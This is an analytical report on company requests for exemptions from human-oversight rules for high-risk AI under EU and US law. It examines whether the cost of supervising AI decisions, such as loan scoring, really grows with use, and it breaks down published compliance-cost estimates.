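# Industry requests for exemptions from human-oversight rules for high-risk AI, and the argument from compliance cost

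## What human-oversight rules require

Human-oversight rules are laws that require people to supervise, and be able to overrule or stop, AI systems whose mistakes could do serious harm. They cover areas such as lending, hiring, medicine, driving and the management of gig workers. The European Union's rules are unusually detailed. Companies there and elsewhere have asked for exemptions, which here include waivers, narrower definitions and postponements. They usually argue that paying people to supervise stops a service from growing. Whether they are right depends first on what the rules require, which varies more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

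Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score applications for personal loans. A woman applies for €8,000, and the bank turns her down because the system gave her a low score after wrongly treating six months of parental leave as unemployment. To catch and correct the mistake, a supervising person would first have to see the case, which is far from certain if refusals go out automatically. They would have to know that the system handles gaps in income badly, and find the gap among the factors behind the score. They would also have to distrust a precise-looking number and have the power to reverse the refusal. EU law addresses nearly every one of these steps.

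### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a legally defined category. According to an October 2026 overview in the National Law Review, AI can fall into this category in two ways. It can serve as a safety component in goods that EU product law already covers, such as medical devices, or it can have one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The oversight requirements were postponed in July 2026 and will start to apply in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for products.

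The European Commission's *Essential Services* examples include a system like the bank's, which turns payment behaviour and income into a score to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. They leave out AI that values collateral, helps applicants fill in the form, or handles complaints after a refusal.

Having a human reviewer does not by itself stop an AI system from being classed as high-risk. The European Commission treats a recruitment tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even though recruiters can override the rankings, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. The Commission does not treat a tool that only summarises medical reports for a benefits official as high-risk, because summarising is a narrow procedural task and the official must still go through the relevant information in the reports.

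The Act then splits the work between two roles. In the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that buys scoring software is a deployer, and a bank that writes its own is both. In one of the Commission's examples, the deployer is a credit agency that runs the scoring system and passes the scores to lenders. That would seem to make the agency responsible for staffing the oversight, rather than the lender that refuses the applicant.

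*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, is mostly about design. Its first paragraph requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, with suitable interface tools to help them. Under the second, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The third requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and allows two types. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a flag on credit applications where the model's confidence is low, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained credit officer review the flagged applications.

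The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. Applied to the loan, it comes to this:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when something is off. The credit officer should know that the model copes badly with career breaks.
2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act singles out systems that advise a person who then decides, and many credit scores work that way.
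3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 540 tells the officer little unless the software also shows what pulled it down.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced.
5. Intervene while it runs, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. For a lender this might be a switch that sends every application to staff.

These four paragraphs of Article 14 do not require a person to review every loan application. They set no number of overseers, no maximum caseload and no minimum time per case. A fifth paragraph requires two people to confirm each match, but only for remote biometric identification. An argument that Article 14 forces a bank to pay for the review of each application is therefore based on a duty that the article does not contain. However, a provider could require such a review in its instructions, which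 the deployer would then have to follow.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people like the loan applicant that they are subject to it. They can largely decide how to organise their own staff to do this. A bank fulfils the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal-governance rules of financial services law, but it must still assign competent people to oversight.

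The requirement that humans can "effectively" oversee a system is hard to interpret. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies the lack of clear standards as an unsolved problem. Nobody has settled when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. Regulators are trying to fill the gap, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written a *Human oversight guideline* of more than thirty pages on Article 14 alone. Until someone sets a threshold, a company cannot easily estimate the cost of compliance, but it may also be able to comply on paper for very little.

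### Four kinds of rule

The AI Act mostly requires people to monitor AI systems. Other laws require people to do quite different things, and a complaint about "human oversight" can be about any of these requirements.

A sign-off rule requires a person to take part in each decision, so that nothing takes effect until someone has acted. This arrangement is a human in the loop. The EU's Platform Work Directive has a clear example. The directive is a 2024 law on people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and its Article 10(5), in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, reserves to a human being any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. An algorithm may hand out deliveries all day, but it may not fire a courier. (Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes close to a sign-off rule by restricting decisions based solely on automated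 processing.)

A monitoring rule lets the system act by itself while a person, called a human on the loop, watches and can step in. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are monitoring rules. So is another part of the Platform Work Directive, which is more explicit about staff than the AI Act. Platforms must oversee the effects of their automated decisions on workers and evaluate them at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. They must also provide "sufficient human resources" for this work, but the directive does not define "sufficient". The overseers need the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for using it, a protection that Article 26 of the AI Act does not include.

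An appeal rule brings in a person only after the decision, and only if someone asks. The new Consumer Credit Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives loan applicants a right to human intervention whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, so a bank cannot remove the right by having a clerk approve each score. An applicant can demand an explanation of the assessment and its logic, give her own view, and request a review of the decision. A lender that rejects her must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive covers personal loans but not mortgages. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), the rules have applied since 20 November 2026, to credit of up to €100,000. The woman refused €8,000 could therefore use the right today, about a year before the AI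 Act's duties apply to her bank, at least if her country has put the directive into national law.

The last kind might be called a presence rule. Its drafters were writing for human workers and assumed someone would be there. Section 392.22 of the US federal trucking regulations, as written for human drivers, requires the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, within ten minutes. A company that wants to run a truck without a driver must keep a person in the cab, find another way to get the triangles onto the road, or obtain an exemption. Such an exemption differs from one under the AI Act because putting out triangles was never a way of supervising software. The open question is whether something else warns other motorists equally well.

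The Platform Work Directive also shows that a legal duty can be adopted without taking effect on time. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). A few days before it, Human Rights Watch counted eight governments, including Germany's, that had not even published a draft (*EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, 2026). The European Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute was not especially alarmed by the lateness and saw a more serious danger in states such as the Czech Republic using the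 directive to weaken labour law elsewhere, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). In the meantime, a courier in most of the EU whose account is closed by an algorithm cannot rely on Article 10(5) itself against the platform.

### Taking part is not the same as overseeing

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives good reasons not to rank human-oversight rules by how much human involvement they require, with sign-off at the top. It replaces the loop metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If a decision results anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

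The bank could build either design with nearly the same screen. In one, every refusal waits until an officer clicks "approve", while in the other it goes out after an hour unless the officer clicks "stop". Baum and Laux think the officer's role differs in kind between the two, although a well-known engineering scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels, as if the second were only slightly more automatic.

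Neither design amounts to oversight by itself. If an officer must approve every decision but clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading, the approval protects nobody. This is nominal review, in which a person formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information or authority to change them. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system, and positioned to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They treat this role as always corrective. A well-run monitoring arrangement can therefore protect applicants better than compulsory sign-off, even though a person is involved in far fewer of the decisions.

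Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion on more practical grounds in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn that bad design can produce an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. In the loan case, the officer gets the blame for a refusal that the software gave her no way to question.

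Both papers develop concepts and do not measure how reviewers perform. Baum and Laux also say that they do not aim to interpret the AI Act's own terms, so a court could read Article 14 differently. The Act separates the roles of decision-maker and overseer less clearly than their scheme does. Article 14's warning about automation bias applies in particular to systems that advise a human decision-maker, and in those systems the overseer will often be the decision-maker. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they regard it as a design problem, since someone who runs a process loses some of the distance needed to judge it. One of their remedies is to add a second layer of people.

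At the bank, the loan officer would decide cases, and a colleague in the risk department would check every month whether refusals were concentrated among people back from parental leave. The colleague might well spot a pattern that no officer could see from single files. But unless the bank holds its answers until the check is done, the woman in the example will already have been refused, and the check will only change later decisions. She would need either a good officer or an appeal.

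### How the work grows with use

Companies object to these rules mainly because of how they affect scaling, which here means extending an AI service to more users, vehicles, patients or decisions, not training larger models. The four kinds of rule affect a service very differently as it scales.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year and a person must sign off on each decision. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each application, the work takes about 16,700 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time staff. If the reviewer spends ten seconds, it takes under 280 hours, about two months of one person's time. The cost of complying with the same legal wording can therefore differ by a factor of sixty depending on whether the review is genuine, and any estimate of the cost of "human review" needs to specify which kind it covers. If the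 rule instead requires review only when an applicant appeals, and one in twenty of 30,000 refused applicants does so, the bank has 1,500 cases to review, which one person could handle at an hour each.

If applications double, both figures double, but an appeal rule starts from a much smaller base, which the bank can shrink further by making fewer bad decisions. Sign-off rules can also be narrow. The workload under the one in the Platform Work Directive grows with the number of account suspensions and similar penalties, not with the number of meals delivered.

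A presence rule is the most rigid of the four. If a company meets it by keeping someone in every cab, each additional truck needs another person, however much the software improves.

The cost of complying with monitoring rules is the hardest to predict. Part of it is design work, which the provider pays for once per system and can spread over every customer. The rest depends on how many cases or vehicles one overseer can properly watch, and neither the AI Act nor the Platform Work Directive sets that number. If volume doubles, a team that samples files and studies monthly totals may need few extra people, while one that must react within seconds probably needs more.

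AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions without asking at each step, make the problem worse because the number of things to check can rise even when the number of customers doesn't. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she approves each one, she loses the time the agent was meant to save, but if she only looks at totals afterwards, she may find out too late that it has been brushing off her students.

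This looks a lot like the industry's complaint, but Baum and colleagues would keep the human overseer. They propose that she set the rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. They say this would arguably satisfy Article 14. Oversight would still take her time, but the routine work would no longer have to increase with every message the agent sends.

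## What companies ask for and the argument they give

Companies ask governments for more time to comply with human-oversight rules, a definition that excludes their product, or permission to protect people in some other way. They rarely ask for human oversight to be abolished. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited requests for relief in September 2025, when it asked businesses and the public which federal rules were unnecessarily holding AI back.

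### The White House request

According to OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most federal rules predate modern AI and often assume that people do the work. OSTP thinks some of these assumptions do not suit AI, including requirements for human review, intervention and continuous supervision.

OSTP groups the resulting barriers under five headings, two of which bear directly on human oversight. A "regulatory mismatch" arises where a rule rests on "human-centered assumptions", and OSTP's first example is "mandatory human supervision". It believes that agencies can often achieve the purpose of such a rule while applying it flexibly, through waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes, conditional approvals or time-limited experiments. A "structural incompatibility" is harder to fix. If a statute says that a human must make the decision,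 the agency may have no flexibility to use, and Congress might have to change the law. (The other headings are unclear rules, rules aimed at AI itself, and organisational problems, such as agencies that don't realise what waivers they can grant.)

OSTP wrote that AI's benefits cannot come from complete deregulation, and it asked for changes that would preserve each rule's objectives. But it did not ask in any of its six questions what a rule costs to follow or how much harm the supervising person prevents, so a company could answer all six in full without giving either number.

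### Six forms of request

A delay postpones the duty without changing it. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposed moving the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to August 2027, and their enforcement to August 2028, because the technical standards were late. Providers would have had about six months between the publication of the standards and the deadline, while companies thought that some standards would take at least twelve months to put into practice. For the bank in the loan example, a delay extends the time during which the Act does not require anyone to be able to catch the parental-leave mistake.

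A company can also ask the regulator to declare that a rule does not cover its product. US banks have tried this with 2011 guidance on how to test, document and monitor the models they use in financial decisions. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) argued that certain forms of AI should not count as "models". Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, asked the Federal Reserve to clarify that the guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Regulators issued new guidance in 2026. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, approved of removing a framework that did not fit large language models, but saw a risk in not replacing it.

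Removing a sector goes further because it exempts every company in it. Hacker and colleagues suggested taking credit scoring and insurance off the AI Act's high-risk list in exchange for updates to financial law. They would take employment off too, but only once the EU had adopted a separate directive for it. Medical devices and machinery would be regulated through their own product laws instead of directly under the Act, and legislators would have to update those laws by August 2028. Any product sector that missed the date would fall back under the Act. Without that condition, a sector could lose its duties under the Act and never get new ones to replace them.

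A single company can ask for a waiver or a similar individual exemption. A waiver suspends a rule for named parties, usually for a limited time and on conditions. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), whose research centre gets some of its funding from companies, complain in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that this route is slow. General Motors petitioned the US road-safety regulator in January 2018 for exemptions for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and General Motors withdrew the petition in 2020 without receiving a decision.

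Companies can also get waivers through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company operates with some rules relaxed while the regulator gathers evidence. TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology executives with more than 100 member companies, asked for sandboxes and time-limited waivers, and wants agencies to use the results to retire rules that turn out to be unnecessary. Business Roundtable also wants sandboxes, with a clear route from the trial to full compliance. The two requests are compatible, but which one a regulator has in mind affects whether the company eventually has to meet the rule or the rule may be retired.

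TechNet's most ambitious request is for agencies to replace "mandates for manual oversight" and rules that fix product designs with standards for outcomes such as safety and reliability. For example, a self-driving car would need a safety record statistically equal to or better than that of human drivers, instead of a steering wheel.

A target for the bank might cap the share of wrongful refusals and leave the bank to decide whether people should check its refusals. The regulator would then have to count wrongful refusals, which is harder than counting crashes because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

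### Few requests are about human reviewers

TechNet is unusually specific about which human tasks it objects to. It names the rule on warning triangles for stopped trucks, which two companies have proposed replacing with beacons on the cab. It also names the limits on drivers' working hours, which make little sense for software because it does not get tired. It says the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, on brokers' access to markets, relies on manual risk checks that are incompatible with machine learning. It also objects to federal cybersecurity standards that often stop AI from controlling parts of the electricity grid without human authorisation, because waiting for a person may delay the response to a fast-moving fault.

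Cost plays little part in these examples. A driverless truck has nobody on board to put out warning triangles, and a grid operator may react too slowly however many colleagues she has. TechNet's objections would mostly still apply if human labour were free, because TechNet is arguing that a particular human task no longer makes sense, rather than that the task is worthwhile but too expensive.

The Consumer Bankers Association comes closer to an argument about scaling. The 2011 guidance requires an independent party to review the bank's validation of each model, which the association calls "increasingly burdensome" as banks use more models. It asks regulators to confirm that the lowest-risk models do not necessarily need this review. But the work grows with the number of models, not the number of customers. If the bank in the example used one model to score a million applications instead of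 100,000, it would still have one model to validate. The association also wants the guidance to apply to lenders that are not banks, so part of its complaint is that competitors avoid the cost.

Other complaints about the same guidance are broader, and neither of the two described here is specifically about having a person review individual decisions. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for exemptions for lower-risk models and said that extensive documentation and oversight requirements slow deployment and raise costs. The Bank Policy Institute, another banking group, blamed outdated supervision for delays to fraud-detection tools, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

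The most common complaint by far is that American states have different AI laws. Business Roundtable counted more than 1,100 AI-related state bills in 2025 and asked for federal rules to override state ones. It did not name any human-review rule in its reply. The same complaint came up in replies to HHS (2025), the US health department's own request for comments on speeding up AI in clinical care. That request drew nearly 500 replies, according to *HHS Asks the Public*, a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The Federation of American Hospitals replied that differing state laws severely limit the ability "to deploy AI at scale" (FAH 2026). A single national law would completely resolve this complaint even if it required a clinician to approve every AI decision, so the complaint is not an argument against human oversight.

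Health insurers are harder to classify. PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reports that many state bills would require a person to sign off on insurers' AI-generated decisions, although the bills often don't specify how thorough the review must be. Insurers warn that a patchwork of state mandates could raise compliance burdens and divert money from patient care. The concern about diverting money is a cost argument, and it applies to rules that include human sign-off. But AHIP, the insurers' trade group, proposes a "consistent, national approach", which might or might not include human sign-off.

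In medicine, companies sometimes cite human review as a reason for lighter rules. The Consumer Technology Association objects to health regulations designed around "human-led decision-making", but it also asks regulators not to restrict AI-written messages to patients, provided that clinicians review the messages or patients get a suitable disclosure. TechNet similarly wants the US Food and Drug Administration to limit its authority over medical software to AI that directly informs diagnosis and treatment, and to recognise that licensed clinicians remain responsible for care even when they use AI. It is hard to use clinicians' judgement to justify lighter regulation of the software while arguing elsewhere that their involvement is an outdated formality.

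### What European companies told researchers

Hacker and colleagues held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting 40 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. They spoke to civil-society groups and to companies of various sizes that supply or use AI, in fields such as banking, health care and manufacturing. They chose participants to get a range of views, so the interviews can show what some companies worry about but not how common those worries are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work.

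The companies were broadly positive about the AI Act's aims, and the white paper concludes that the Act is not their main obstacle. Overlapping laws trouble them more. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, overlaps by about 90% with the risk-management rules that German banks already follow.

Hacker and colleagues call human oversight "a recurring concern" and say that moving medical devices and machinery out of the Act's direct reach would mainly affect oversight. They publish little evidence for this. They sorted what they heard into more than fifty categories, from redundant documentation to sceptical investors, but none is human oversight. The clearest statement comes from Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the German company Tiplu, who called human oversight the only "really new" element in the Act.

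Both supporters and opponents of an exemption can cite Soeder's remark. If everything else in the Act duplicates existing law, then oversight is the only duty that adds a new cost for companies, but it is also the only protection people would lose if lawmakers took a sector out of the Act without adding an equivalent rule to that sector's own law.

Interviewees said more about Article 26, which sets the deployer's duties. One AI provider said that customers had become less willing to buy and that it had to "take away their fear", especially about their duty to ensure that their data suits the purpose. An industrial company with more than 4,000 software applications expected almost all of them to become AI systems and predicted an "insane administrative effort" to fulfil its obligations. It may have overestimated the problem, since Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems, and most software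 in a large industrial company probably has nothing to do with hiring, credit or safety. If a company holds back because it fears a duty it does not have, clearer guidance would help it more than an exemption.

The white paper nonetheless proposes reconsidering Article 26's monitoring duties wherever they duplicate other law. It argues that tort law, under which people can claim compensation for harm, already obliges companies to monitor the products they use. It would keep the specific duties to inform others when something goes wrong. Tort law might be a poor substitute for the woman refused a loan, because she could use it only after the harm, and only if she discovered the mistake.

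The civil-society groups opposed a general delay, which they feared would reopen the whole Act, and preferred a temporary moratorium for small companies. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation, thought that "simplification" often served as cover for dismantling protections. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital-rights group, pointed out that nobody yet knew how the Act would work in practice, and asked what kind of innovation it was supposedly stifling, and for whom. Until the duties apply, companies' claims about what oversight will cost are forecasts, as are their critics' claims about what it will prevent.

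### Who opposed relief

In the United States, some groups rejected OSTP's question itself. EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, asked OSTP to withdraw the request because it asked only about rules that hinder AI, not about gaps in protection. Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025) made the same demand in *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, and noted that the American Council on Education had used its reply to call for human oversight of administrative processes. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2025) suggested that the supposed mismatches may be the principles that keep AI fair and "human-centered".

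EPIC also argued that if the government changes the rules, a business that spent money on following them loses its investment, while a rival that took shortcuts gains. Companies might take this argument more seriously. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the company Empion, similarly told Hacker and colleagues that firms that genuinely try to comply with the AI Act are at a disadvantage while others ignore it.

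Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy organisation, opposed suspending or weakening any consumer, labour, environmental or civil-rights law for AI "experimentation". It accused the administration of treating Americans as "test subjects rather than rights-holders". It also doubted that regulation was holding AI back, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had reached record valuations under the existing rules. This is a fair reply to the claim that regulation is crippling the industry as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a human-review rule stops a particular lender or insurer from offering a service.

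The medical bodies were more willing to deregulate, but not to remove clinicians. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025) asks for looser rules on health data, and for an independent clinician to review every recommendation to deny care, whether or not AI produced it. Under the rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people, AI already cannot "act alone" to deny or terminate services. The association also wants reviewers to have relevant training, and it repeated its call for clinicians in the loop in *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care*.

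Hospitals have a financial interest here, because they may go unpaid when an insurer denies a claim, and the insurer would pay for the extra reviewers. But hospitals already pay to fight denials, and the association says that insurers eventually pay 70% of the claims they first deny. Counting only the insurer's costs would leave out what hospitals spend on these disputes.

The American College of Radiology (2025), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, accepts part of the industry's argument. It says that many AI tools need a clinician to validate their output, and that without funding for this work there is too little incentive for widespread adoption. But it wants Medicare to pay for the work with new money, not at the expense of other services. It also wants any future autonomous AI to operate only under qualified clinicians, and it warns that rescinding rules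 could in some cases hurt adoption. Its members would earn the fees, but its proposal shows that a government can respond to the cost of human oversight by paying for it.

### The argument in four premises

None of these companies or associations sets out the full argument from the cost of human oversight. Assembled from the parts they do give, it runs as follows:

1. The human work that the rule requires grows with use.
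2. The cost of this work makes wide deployment unviable.
3. The benefits lost as a result outweigh the protection that the human gives.
4. No cheaper safeguard within the rule would do.

The regulator should therefore grant relief.

To show that compliance work grows with use, a company would need staffing records from the same service at different volumes. The records would have to separate hours spent on each decision from hours spent on each model or product. They would also have to exclude work that Article 14 does not require, such as reviewing every loan application.

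Whether the cost of oversight makes deployment unviable depends on what each decision earns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ten-minute review costs €7. A bank that makes €300 on a typical loan would lose some profit, while an app that advances people €50 until payday for a €2 fee would lose money on every customer. The relevant figure is compliance cost, which is what a company spends only because the rule exists. A lender that would check large loans anyway cannot count those checks. The best evidence would be a service that a company withdrew, or never launched, because its accounts showed that oversight cost too much.

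Fruits and colleagues make a somewhat different cost argument, that legal review and documentation impose fixed costs which smaller firms cannot easily absorb. Fixed costs can keep a small firm out of a market, but they don't explain why scaling would be hard, because the cost per customer falls as the firm grows.

To judge the claim that the lost benefits outweigh the protection, a regulator would have to know how many people would get a service only if the rule were relaxed, and what it is worth to them. It would also need to know how many harmful decisions the reviewers stop, preferably from comparing the same system with and without reviewers. Comparing totals would not fully settle the question, because the people who gain and the people who lose may be different. For example, thousands of applicants might get a faster answer while those returning from parental leave are wrongly refused.

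In its self-driving example, TechNet promises equivalent safety, which means that an alternative must protect people at least as well as the rule it replaces. A company that can prove this does not need to justify a possible loss of protection, as it would if it relied on the benefits of a wider service.

Fruits and colleagues would let regulators act before they have this evidence. They argue that waiting has an "option value", since a regulator that holds off can write a better rule once it has seen what goes wrong. Their model is a 2004 US law on commercial spaceflight, which barred most safety regulation until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and obtain their informed consent. Fruits and colleagues recommend waivers and pilot programmes to gather evidence about AI in a similar way. However, Public Citizen's remark about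 test subjects applies much better to a loan applicant, who may not know that her bank has a waiver, than to a space tourist, who chooses the risk.

Finally, a company has to show that it cannot comply more cheaply. The bank could have officers review only refusals or low-confidence scores, or give them software that makes each review quicker. It would need to report what each option costs and how well it works, or cite the words in the rule that forbid it. Companies have many such options under Article 14 of the AI Act and few under a strict sign-off rule.

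Even if all four premises hold, the form of relief has to match the problem. Late standards may justify a delay, but if human review is unaffordable at scale, it will probably still be unaffordable a year later. A waiver requires the premises to hold only for one company's service, while removing credit scoring from the AI Act on grounds of cost would require them to hold for both the bank with €300 of profit per loan and the payday app.

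## What human oversight costs

Compliance cost comes in three forms. The bank in the loan example pays a one-off cost when it commissions a screen that shows its officers what lowered a score. It pays a yearly fixed cost, such as the salary of an analyst who studies the refusals every month, which hardly changes with the number of customers. It also pays a cost per decision each time an officer opens a file. The argument about scaling depends mostly on this last cost.

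Cost estimates in the debate over the EU AI Act range from €319,000 for a small firm to €31 billion for the European economy. Both figures and several others are based on a single 2021 study. None of them measures the cost per decision. Where the estimates can be broken down, human oversight accounts for between zero and about a quarter of the total.

### The study behind most of the numbers

While preparing the Act, the European Commission commissioned *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) from a Brussels think tank and two consultancies. The study was based on the requirements in a 2020 policy paper, not the Act's eventual text. It assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and listed the tasks that each of five requirements would create. It then estimated the minutes per task,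 priced the time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of software, outside services and extra staff.

The result was €29,277 per system per year. Robustness and accuracy made up the largest share at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764, or 27% of the total. The rest was for record-keeping, information for users and training data.

The €7,764 consists of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's working year, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of work on recruitment, upgrades and staff training. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would accept, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems.

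A tenth of a post is about 195 hours a year. If the bank receives 100,000 applications, that allows seven seconds for each, which is enough time to study totals and samples but not to read every file. A ten-minute review of every application, at the €7 assumed earlier, would cost €700,000 a year. The €7,764 is therefore roughly what a monitoring rule would cost, and using it for a sign-off rule would understate the cost by a factor of about ninety.

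The oversight estimate could be too low even for monitoring. Most of the experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn, and doubling that wage would bring oversight to about €15,000. If fifty banks buy the same scoring software, each must also assign its own overseers under Article 26, and a single charge per system may not cover them all. But companies already do some of this work, and Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to cut the cost of all five requirements by about 36% by 2025, to €18,629 per system. This lower figure is the relevant one under the definition of compliance cost.

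### €319,000 for a small firm

In March 2026, more than forty industry associations wrote to EU legislators, who were negotiating the "AI omnibus", a package of changes to the Act. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), published by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, citing "the Commission's own analysis".

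The €319,000 is the top of a range in the study by Renda and colleagues, which carries a legal notice that it reflects only its authors' views. A firm with 50 employees, one AI product and no quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how a company designs and checks its products) would pay between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year. A firm of the same size that already has such a system would pay between €159,000 and €202,000.

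The underlying numbers came largely from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, about what it costs to certify medical devices. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at a workshop thought his estimates the most realistic. He had described a firm with 100 employees, and the study scaled his numbers down by treating half of most costs as fixed and half as proportional to staff. Applying the same rule to each item gives this breakdown of the €319,000:

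| Type of cost | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | €206,000 | Setting up systems for quality and information security, training staff, and one full-time person to maintain the quality system |
| Certification | €88,000 | Outside audits of both systems and a review of the product's file |
| Documentation | €25,000 | Technical files and evidence for the auditors |
| Human oversight of the AI | €0 | Nothing |

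The "Oversight" line in the original table, €62,400 a year, is the salary of the person who keeps the quality system up to date. It could be mistaken for the cost of supervising AI, but it would be the same if the AI system ran with no human supervision.

Meeting the five requirements themselves costs the firm another €29,277 a year, which brings the first-year total to about €348,000. Human oversight accounts for €7,764 of that, or 2%. If a regulator waived only oversight, the firm would still pay about €340,000. If overseers cost twice as much as the study assumed, their share would rise to about 4%. A firm that cannot afford €348,000 has a good case for help with quality management and certification, but almost no case, based on this total, for a waiver of human oversight.

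The waiver would matter more to a firm with lower compliance costs. Renda and colleagues also estimated that a simpler form of certification, in which an outside body examines one product, would cost up to €23,000. Compliance in the first year would then cost about €52,000, and removing oversight, along with the examination of it, would save roughly €10,300, or a fifth. That might keep a barely profitable product viable. The experts they consulted doubted that outside bodies would offer this service for software, but the Act as adopted lets providers of most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, check their own systems. These providers have lower total costs, and oversight makes up a larger share of them.

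The €150,000 a year is harder to trace, because the associations' footnote explains only the other sums. The study estimates that maintaining and auditing a quality system costs €71,400 a year. Adding the cost of the five requirements brings the total to about €101,000, of which oversight makes up 8%.

### €600,000 and 40% of profits

The associations also wrote that initial costs reach €600,000 once certification and staff are included. They credited this figure to *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study of what it would take to follow the technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements. *European AI Standards* draws on interviews with 23 organisations, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, so he knows the work well and has a commercial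 interest in it.

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece by DIGITALEUROPE's director general (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), breaks the €600,000 total into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. Calling the whole sum "initial" is misleading, because at least the operating costs recur every year. It is also unclear whether the operating costs already include personnel. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the same research, gives a yearly cost starting at about €200,000 for small and medium-sized firms.

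None of the three parts is a price for human oversight. Some of the €100,000 for staff may go to people who supervise AI, but DIGITALEUROPE describes these staff as "dedicated compliance personnel", which sounds more like people who prepare files. The interviewees were also forecasting, since the standards were not yet final.

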